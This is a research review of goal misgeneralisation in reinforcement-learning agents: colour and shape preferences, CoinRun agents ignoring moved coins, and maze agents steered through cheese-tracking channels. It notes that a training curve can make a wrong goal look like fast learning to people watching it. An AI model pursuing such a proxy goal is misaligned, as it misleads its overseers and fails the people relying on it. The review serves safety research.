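Later work by Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that shape generally guided agents more than colour did. They trained the agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach objects in three colours and four shapes. The preference depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.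 Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any feature. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and objects, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the preference.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in sequence, which is closer to how fine-tuned agents learn. They started with 12 agents, each trained on one object, and fine-tuned copies of each on 8 possible second goals, giving 108 agents including the originals. They tested each agent in 276 unfamiliar environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

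For each agent, every object was given a score, similar to a chess rating, fitted on three quarters of the object pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required the agents to choose between these objects.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, but had also learned to value crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on the red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

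Brown and Young built a model that explains both effects. In a simplified version, each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its two features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth 1. If all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's features gains

(1 − v) / 2,

where v is what the goal was already worth when that stage began.

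| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the red cross is worth 0.5 before the second stage begins, because the agent already values red. Only 0.5 is left to divide between red and cross. The agent learns to reach the red cross reliably, but it would prefer a red diamond (1.25) to the red cross (1).

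In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, excluding near-ties, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage and 87.1% for one that used both stages but not their order. Earlier training therefore mattered a good deal, but its order mattered much less overall. These percentages are for the data used to fit the model, but its average error barely increased on held-out training sequences.

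Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is a weakness because the seed mattered so much in the yellow-line experiments. Their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single case. The feature values summarise the agents' behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks.

A fine-tuned agent's good performance on the new task can therefore depend largely on a feature it learned earlier. In some of the two-stage runs, reward did not dip when the goal changed, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features. Someone watching the training curve could mistake this for fast learning of the intended goal.

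### How many training levels must separate the goal from its proxy

In all of these experiments, each training stage always paired one colour with one shape. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examined what happens when a few training levels separate the intended goal from a proxy, such as a maze corner where the cheese usually lies. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. Such levels separate the goal from the proxy during training, much as crossed images separate colour from shape in a test.

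A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to teach the agent the intended goal. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents needed about 10% in two of the worlds: the maze with cheese in the corner, and the world where the agent had to collect keys and open chests. In the third world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The required share depends on the environment, so none of these numbers is a safe general rule.

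Adaptive selection can lower the requirement by showing the agent more of the levels where it has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the method selects more of those high-regret levels without anyone having to identify the proxy in advance. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels.

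In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training failed but every adaptive method led to correct generalization. The most advanced method also edited levels to make new ones. When it had access to the exact best score for each level, it led to correct generalization in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

Designers usually don't know the best achievable score on a level, so the practical version instead used the highest score the agent had ever obtained on it. If an agent has always done badly on a level, this estimate makes its regret look small, and the method is unlikely to show it the level again. This probably explains why the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world.

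All of these methods need a correct reward on the distinguishing levels, and designers may not have one for situations they didn't anticipate. The agents received grids of yes-or-no values instead of pictures, so the results are limited evidence of whether a visual encoder would learn to separate the goal from the proxy.

### Predicting the choice before fine-tuning

If designers cannot add levels that distinguish colour from shape, they might still want to predict which feature the agent will learn. A natural guess is the feature that a probe can decode more easily before training.

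*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found some support for this in image classifiers. In untrained networks, linear probes decoded colour most accurately, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two of these features both gave the correct label. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, as the original ranking predicted. This held for two architectures. But with only two pairs of features, the results would match the ranking by chance one time in four. This comparison also measured only how well probes could decode the features, not which one the classifier follows when they conflict.

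Pretraining can change which feature a network relies on. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained an image classifier to distinguish dogs from cats when the animals' colours correlated with the labels. The classifier depended on colour when it started from random weights, but depended more on the kind of animal when it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet already contains dogs and cats, so pretraining might not give the same advantage for a target that the encoder was never trained to recognise.

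Researchers tested the prediction on many more features using text classifiers, not images or agents. They paired 37 features two at a time, such as a passage's language and whether it contained code. In one case, all the Spanish passages contained code and all the English ones were prose. The crossed test used Spanish prose and English code. They trained classifiers on 663 pairs of features, matching each pair both ways round.

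For each pairing, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and separately trained a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the passage. They found that one number per feature, its "feature strength", approximately predicted the result:

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Preference here means the classifier's average log-odds in favour of A on the crossed passages. When the researchers left a pair out and predicted its winner from the other pairs, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

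A feature could have very different strengths for probes and fine-tuned classifiers. For probes, strength mostly depended on how far the feature moved the average activation, as with the background in the room. Fine-tuned classifiers often relied on features that moved it very little, such as a single planted word.

Probe strength and fine-tuning strength had a rank correlation of 0.63 across the 37 features, which is closer to moderate than weak, though the researchers call it weak. It had been 0.87 on the first 21 features they tried. At the last token before the model's answer, the size of a feature's effect on the activation had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its fine-tuning strength. An average over the whole passage therefore seems to miss some of what fine-tuning uses. For an agent, the equivalent would be to measure the representation that the head receives instead of an average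 over the image.

AI agents carried out much of this work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote it up thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. Earlier evidence was mixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes one study in which models tended to follow features that probes could extract easily, and another in which the features that probes extracted well differed from those that mattered during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) supports the first result for language models trained with rewards, a setting closer to an agent's.

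Even if extractability matters, a probe trained on paired images may not help a designer choose between encoders. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for probes trained on images in which each digit always had its own texture. Across ten frozen representations, ranging from raw pixels to well-known pretrained encoders, the probes averaged 98.7% accuracy on matching images and 0.5% on images where digit and texture conflicted. That second average means none of the ten can have scored above 5% on the conflicting images. From these results, a designer would have expected a texture shortcut with every representation, but the dogs-and-cats experiment suggests that the outcome of fine-tuning can depend on the starting representation.

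### What a crossed test leaves open about the encoder

If a capable agent reliably goes to the yellow gem instead of the red line, its encoder must represent some difference between the two objects. But the choice doesn't show whether the encoder fails to represent shape, the head doesn't use it, or the head uses it but gives more weight to colour.

Testing more pairs of objects can reveal the last possibility. An agent that chooses the gem over a red line may still choose a green line over the gem, which would be hard to explain if shape had no influence. If shape never changes the agent's choice, a probe trained and tested on lines and gems in every colour could show whether the encoder still represents shape. Neither Ramanauskas and Şimşek nor Brown and Young tried this.

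Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the cause may lie in more than one part of the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers typically contributed more to picking up a cue and later layers more to losing information about the target, with no single layer responsible for either. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that after training on images where colour and shape always went together, shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training. If the same happens in an agent, retraining its head on crossed levels may recover only part of what the encoder could once represent.

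## CoinRun: what attribution said about the coin and the wall

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids buzzsaws, lava and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the right end. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level, and an agent that trains on many thousands of them can't easily memorise them all, so it has to learn to jump and dodge. But the coin is always at the right end, so heading for the coin and heading right earn the same reward.

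Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable location. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles. Shah and colleagues show the same behaviour in videos they describe as cherry-picked.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it on many levels, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them. A policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it on 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was simply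 better at staying alive. On one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. Seeing the coin may therefore have slightly affected their behavior.

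Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures (to about a third, by one reader's estimate from an early graph). Randomizing it in more levels reduced them further, so the network can evidently learn to pursue the coin.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal definition of intention to these results. Roughly, an agent intended to get the coin if it would have acted differently had the coin been guaranteed anyway. By this definition, the ordinary agent did not intend to get the coin, but an agent trained with coins in varied positions did. The definition concerns behaviour, so the ordinary agent's encoder might still represent the coin.

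### Finding features and blinding the agent to them

In 2020, two years before Langosco and colleagues published their paper, other researchers examined the network of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. The network took a single 64 × 64 image and produced ten numbers. Nine were scores for the available actions, which make up the policy. The tenth, called the value estimate, was the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step needed. The agent failed about 1 in 200 levels.

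The researchers concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found the features easiest to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each a grid of activations covering the image. Their method began with attribution, an estimate of how much each part of an input or layer contributed to an output. They used a version called integrated gradients. It raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and tracks how sensitive the value estimate V is to each activation on the way. The attribution for activation aᵢ is

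Aᵢ = aᵢ × (average of ∂V/∂aᵢ along the path).

The attributions add up to the difference between the actual value estimate, V, and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. If V were a weighted sum of the layer's activations, each attribution would be the activation times its weight.

A layer has thousands of activations, too many to inspect one by one. The researchers computed attributions for a few thousand images and compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers handled the positive and negative parts separately. Each pattern is a direction in the layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and most of these directions were close to a single channel.

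They then named each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One direction's patches showed coins, another's buzzsaws, and another's enemies moving left. Colouring game images by attribution showed that coins usually raised the value estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

These names were guesses, so the researchers tested two of them by editing the network's weights. To blind the agent to buzzsaws, they removed the buzzsaw direction v from the activations a before the next layer could use it:

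a′ = a − ((v · a) / (v · v)) v.

They did the same for enemies moving left and ran every version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
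| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased deaths from the intended hazard. The second also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Removing the buzzsaw direction only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It caused about 39% as many extra buzzsaw deaths as making the buzzsaws invisible, and further editing could raise this only to about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

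This is much stronger evidence than the coloured images. The researchers found the directions through the value estimate, but the deaths show that the policy used them too. The researchers did not blind the agent to coins. Doing so might have changed little on ordinary levels, because an agent that keeps running right will reach the coin anyway.

The only evidence about the coin came from attribution, on levels where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. The researchers used a toy example to show why this makes the two objects' effects hard to separate. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training on images that show both objects does not favour either split.

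The "coin" direction might also have depended on the coin's usual surroundings. Once, a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall activated it and raised the value estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step.

### Running the tools on moved coins

Members of Langosco's team examined this question in an early report on their experiment. They confirmed that the 2020 agent also ran past moved coins. When they applied the 2020 tools to levels with moved coins, they found that the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They also extracted new directions from these levels, but none responded to coins alone. Several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, a result the team members called somewhat inconclusive.

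They also plotted the value estimate over one episode. It may have risen slightly at the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall. They concluded that both the value estimate and the policy had come to favour the end of the level over the coin.

The lead researcher on the 2020 work agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but had several objections to the analysis of its network. One was that the game had changed. The original CoinRun paints two small squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed, and the 2020 agent had learned to play with them. The levels with moved coins came from a later version, part of the Procgen collection, which doesn't have the squares. Their absence could affect the coin's attribution in particular, because the coin direction also responded strongly to the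 horizontal-speed square when the agent was running right at full speed. Any drop in that attribution could therefore have come from moving the coin, changing the version of the game, or both.

Another objection was that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The factorization keeps only the directions that matter most. If the coin still raised the value estimate, but by less than before, the factorization could have omitted its direction, and the display would have shown no effect.

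He also warned against reading too much into the example patches. They show only the inputs that activate a direction most, so a direction that responds weakly to coins can still have coins in most of its patches. In the 2020 agent, all the patches for one direction contained buzzsaws, but during play that direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The mixed patches are therefore weak evidence that the network has no separate response to coins.

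Even a real drop in the coin's attribution would have two possible explanations. Suppose the coin direction normally has an activation of 2 and the value estimate rises by 1.5 points per unit of activation, so the attribution is 3 points. If moving the coin reduces the attribution to 0.9 points, the activation may have fallen to 0.6, which would mean the earlier layers detect moved coins less well. Or the activation may still be 2 and the value estimate may now rise by only 0.45 points per unit, which would mean the later layers detect the coin but give it less weight.

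Testers could answer these objections with a control that uses one version of the game throughout. They would find the coin direction on ordinary levels, keep it fixed, and measure its activation and its attribution separately on levels with moved coins. The 2020 researchers had published trained networks for both versions, so testers would not need to train a new agent.

### What the 2022 paper adds

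Langosco and colleagues (2022) used a simpler kind of attribution, the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, which didn't require them to choose directions. On both ordinary and altered levels, the end wall received large attributions, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws received them only occasionally.

These maps also have weaknesses. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in a pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the whole object. The researchers also blurred the maps, which may have diluted the attribution of a small coin more than that of a long wall. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret (a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate), so they looked only at the magnitudes. They say the maps alone show only that the wall appears more important than the coin, which may still matter somewhat.

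Their other tests are more convincing because they measured the effects of the coin and the wall directly. In a sample of 950, the coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate. The researchers also made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. The agent went straight through in all 114 trials.

These results change the earlier conclusion about the wall. The value estimate depends on the wall, but the policy does not seem to aim for it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the value estimate learned a location as a substitute for the coin, while the policy learned a direction of travel.

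The behavioural finding survives the objections, and so does the finding that the wall affects the value estimate more than the coin does. The claim that the 2020 agent's coin direction lost its influence when the coin moved has not been established, because nobody in these exchanges reported running the control. The 950 measurements also don't show that the encoder fails to represent the coin.

### Why the value estimate can differ from the policy

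Agents like these have a policy head, often called the actor, and a value head, called the critic. During play, only the actor chooses actions. The critic's estimate helps train the actor, but estimating value accurately can require information that choosing an action does not.

Discounting alone makes the wall useful to the CoinRun critic. If an agent is certain to reach the coin, its value estimate should be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, when the coin is 100 steps away and about 0.99 when it is 10 steps away. On ordinary levels, the wall reliably indicates that few steps remain, so a good critic's estimate rises when the wall appears, even though the best action may still be to keep running right.

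*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the actor and critic need almost entirely different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs information only about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines how much reward the agent can still earn.

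To see whether this happens in trained networks, they gave the actor and the critic separate encoders and compared each with a shared encoder. They trained the agents on Procgen, which contains CoinRun and 15 other games, and estimated how much information each representation carried about several quantities. The table gives the change relative to the shared encoder for PPO, the training algorithm that the CoinRun agents also used.

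| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one image to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's encoder specialised in information about actions, and the critic's in information about the level and how it unfolds over time. But the actor's encoder carried more information about future reward than a shared encoder did. Garcin and colleagues found that the images contained more of this information, while the fraction the actor's encoder extracted did not change significantly. They attribute the increase to the critic's influence on training, which can steer the agent towards situations that are informative about value.

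The percentages don't transfer directly to the CoinRun agents, whose actor and critic shared an encoder. In the 2020 network, the two heads shared every layer except the last, so they were different weightings of the same 512 numbers. Because those weightings can differ greatly, an attribution map for the value estimate may not show what affects the actor's output. Integrated gradients work for any output of the network, so a tester could also compute attributions for the "move right" score.

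The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature as relevant only to the value estimate. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that played Pong at expert level with only three active neurons in the layer that fed the policy and value heads. One neuron's activation correlated with the value estimate (0.516) but barely differed between actions. Its Fisher ratio, which compares the differences between actions with the variation within each action, was 0.014, against 0.724 and 0.801 for the other two. Yet removing that neuron cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4.

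The paper's explanation, that this neuron encodes value, is incomplete because the value head does not choose actions during play. The policy head must have been using the neuron too, perhaps in combination with the other two, and a statistic computed on one neuron at a time would miss such a combination. This is a single trained network, but it illustrates why a test of the policy has to measure actions.

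### Newer tests of whether the agent represents the coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the representation itself. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and an expert on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played those levels and could ask the expert which action to take next.

The agent, which asked for help whenever it was unsure what to do, asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler interpretation is that training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had never learned what to do after reaching the wall.

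Trinh and colleagues next trained two helper policies to decide when to call the expert. One received the raw image, and the other received only the ordinary agent's penultimate-layer representation. The raw-image helper called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other helper called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and its calls came mostly near ledges. They infer that the agent's representation does not capture the coin's existence.

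The result makes it less likely that the coin is easy to read from the penultimate layer, since a helper rewarded for reaching coins could have benefited from detecting them. But many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so the helper could also do well by asking for help at ledges without detecting any coins. It did far better than asking at random, so detecting coins as well may have added little. A separate anomaly detector, given the same representation, also failed to flag misplaced coins, but it checked for anything unusual, not coins in particular.

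The penultimate layer is also close to the output, where a network may have discarded information that its heads do not use. The coin direction in the 2020 agent was in the third convolutional layer. Both findings would be correct if an agent detected the coin in its early layers and lost that information in later ones.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents using attribution maps and other methods, but each agent trained on only 10 levels, for a million steps. When the 2020 researchers trained agents on 100 levels, the agents completed fewer than 65% of new levels, and their features often responded to irrelevant background objects. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new ones. Maps of agents trained on 10 levels may therefore reveal more about memorised levels than about how a capable agent detects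 a coin.

A linear probe for whether a coin is in view would test more directly what an ordinary agent represents. Researchers could train one at each layer, using levels that place coins independently of walls and ledges.

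## The maze agent that represents the cheese and sometimes walks past it

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese anywhere else, much as the CoinRun agent ignored the coin. They also trained networks with the cheese at a random spot in a larger region, up to 15 × 15 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found an internal signal of the cheese's location in one of these networks and showed that it affects the agent's moves. Yet the agent sometimes walks past the cheese on its way to the corner.

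This network trained on 100,000 random mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and takes a 64 × 64 colour image as input. The agent starts at the bottom left. Heading for the top right corner brings it close to the cheese but doesn't finish the maze, so training also favoured detecting the cheese. That may be why this agent often pursues cheese in new places, while the networks trained with cheese regions of 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 squares did not pursue it outside the top right 5 × 5.

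### When the agent goes to the corner

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner run together at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region, so each one tests whether the agent heads for the cheese or the corner.

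The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a forecaster who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

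The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was large. Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point.

The straight-line distance to the cheese doesn't affect how long the walk takes once the number of steps is known, so an agent that planned its route well would ignore it. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. The evidence for this is thin. In 13 networks with different training regions, the effect of straight-line distance had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The other two features had the expected sign in all 13.

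Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The regression shows that the choice isn't random, but a single rule that weighed the pull of the cheese against that of the corner would be just as predictable. Even with all three features, the regression got 17.6% of mazes wrong.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues plotted the channels as heat maps while they moved the cheese around a fixed maze. In channel 55, a patch of positive activation moved with the cheese. They picked out 11 such channels by eye.

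Since only the cheese moved, the walls and the corner cannot explain why the patch moved. The CoinRun analyses had no comparison this well controlled. Visual inspection is much less informative about the other 117 channels, which might encode the cheese's position weakly or in combination.

Failing to see the target in such maps is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected a maze network from the same source. They saw channels for walls, paths and corners in the first layer, and some in a later block that responded near the mouse (the agent), but none that picked out the cheese. They considered whether the network ignores the cheese because its position in training was so predictable. But they worked from maps of individual mazes, where a channel that follows the cheese is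 easy to overlook, and their network may not have been the one Mini and colleagues studied.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

To test whether the agent uses the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with values from a different maze, a procedure called resampling. The rest of the network still processed the original maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

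They did this in 200 mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at the decision square. That action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% implies that the channels carry information besides the cheese's position and that this information affects the action. The donor maze had different walls, so wall layout is an obvious candidate. Some of these changes may also have come from squares where two actions were so nearly tied that a tiny disturbance could switch them.

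The 40% is hard to interpret on its own because even a perfect cheese signal wouldn't produce 100%. The new position is often down the same branch as the old one and calls for the same move. The agent also ignores cheese that is far from the corner, whether the cheese is real or resampled. A fair ceiling would be how often the action changes at the same squares when the real cheese is moved.

In a further test, Mini and colleagues measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. They repeated the procedure with 11 other channels chosen at random, a control that the main test lacked.

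| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese channels, as it should. But on this measure, most of their effect remained even when the cheese stayed in the same place (0.88 of 1.26). Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only cheese. They note that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence in general, and that many small changes can produce the same average as a few big ones. Most squares in a maze are corridors, where moving the cheese rarely matters, so a large effect at the decision square could easily have little influence on the average.

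### Steering the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid cell corresponding to a chosen square, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. The team wrote more modestly in their original forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, that the technique "often works, but it isn't effortless".

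To measure how well it worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and computed a score for the direct path to it,

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the correct step at the i-th square of a path of t steps. This is a typical probability per step, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

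These scores don't convert directly into success rates, because real paths mix easy steps with hard ones and an agent can recover from a mistake. But a small difference in score can matter a good deal over a whole path. An agent that chose the right move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time.

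Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, but the difference could also be due to how crude the edit was. It raised one number per channel, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations, and each cell in the grid covers about two and a half maze squares. Resampling could separate the two explanations. If activations for all 11 channels, copied from a maze with cheese on the target square, still steered the agent less well than the cheese itself, other channels would have to be involved.

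Squares far from the path to the top right corner were harder to target. The edit raised the agent's chance of reaching squares at every distance from that path, but the chance was lower to begin with for distant squares. The edited agent therefore shared the original agent's weakness, which suggests that the edit acts through the same mechanism as real cheese.

When the agent walks past the cheese, a weak cheese signal doesn't seem to be the reason. Mini and colleagues recorded all of the layer's activations with and without the cheese and took the difference, which they call the cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often acted as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the vector, which roughly doubles the signal, made no difference. They also computed a vector for the corner by comparing mazes with and without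 an open path to the extreme top right. Adding that vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If a weak cheese signal at this layer were the problem, strengthening it should have helped, although a network can also respond oddly to activations larger than any that occurred in training.

The network therefore represents the cheese's position, even in places where the cheese never appeared in training, and that representation influences what the agent does. The agent still misgeneralizes because the corner influences it too, and it doesn't reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where the two conflict. Intervening on the target alone cannot reveal this, so a tester also has to measure whether the agent still goes to the target when the cue leads elsewhere.

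### Is the encoder or the head at fault?

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* puts a number on each part's share of a failure. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) split an agent's regret, its shortfall in reward, into two parts:

recognition regret = best reward with any encoder and head − best reward with this encoder and any head

decision regret = best reward with this encoder and any head − reward of this encoder with its own head

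To estimate them for an agent that fails in a new environment, they freeze its encoder and train a new head there. They also train a complete agent there from scratch. The gain from the new head is the decision regret, and any further gain from the complete agent is the recognition regret.

In the room with the ball, this distinguishes two agents that behave identically, both following the background. One has an encoder that outputs (T, 3Z) and a head that adds the two numbers, while the other's encoder outputs only 3Z. The test uses all four combinations of ball and background equally often.

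| Encoder | Original agent | With a new head | Best possible | Decision regret | Recognition regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (T, 3Z) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3Z only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

As with a probe, the tester needs an environment where the cue doesn't predict the target in either direction. If the environment contained only the two crossed combinations, a new head on the encoder that outputs only 3Z could learn "go right on blue, left on white" and earn full reward. Recognition regret would then be zero even though the encoder doesn't represent the ball at all.

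An example by Hüyük and colleagues has this weakness. In a small game, each image shows the current state as a numeral, with a clock in the corner. The encoder ignores the numeral and outputs only whether the clock reads zero, an odd number or an even number. When the game starts from a different state, the agent earns 0.9 out of a possible 4.737. A new head recovers all of the loss, because in a deterministic game the time is enough to work out the state. Recognition regret is therefore zero. Hüyük and colleagues classify the representation as over-specific, meaning it contains the necessary information plus irrelevant details, even though the encoder doesn't use the numeral.

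Hüyük and colleagues' experiments with trained networks include small mazes where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The door could be at the north end, the centre or the south end of a wall. In training its colour always matched its position, and in the test it was always grey. The researchers filtered each encoder's images to control what it could learn. The regrets below are averages over five runs, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

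| What the agent saw | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full image | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Door position, no colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Colour, no door position | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Neither | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.023 |

As expected, the agent that saw the full image failed mainly because of its head, and the agent that saw only colour failed mainly because of its encoder. But the split varied widely between runs. For the full-image agent, the standard deviation of the recognition regret was 0.388, which is larger than its mean.

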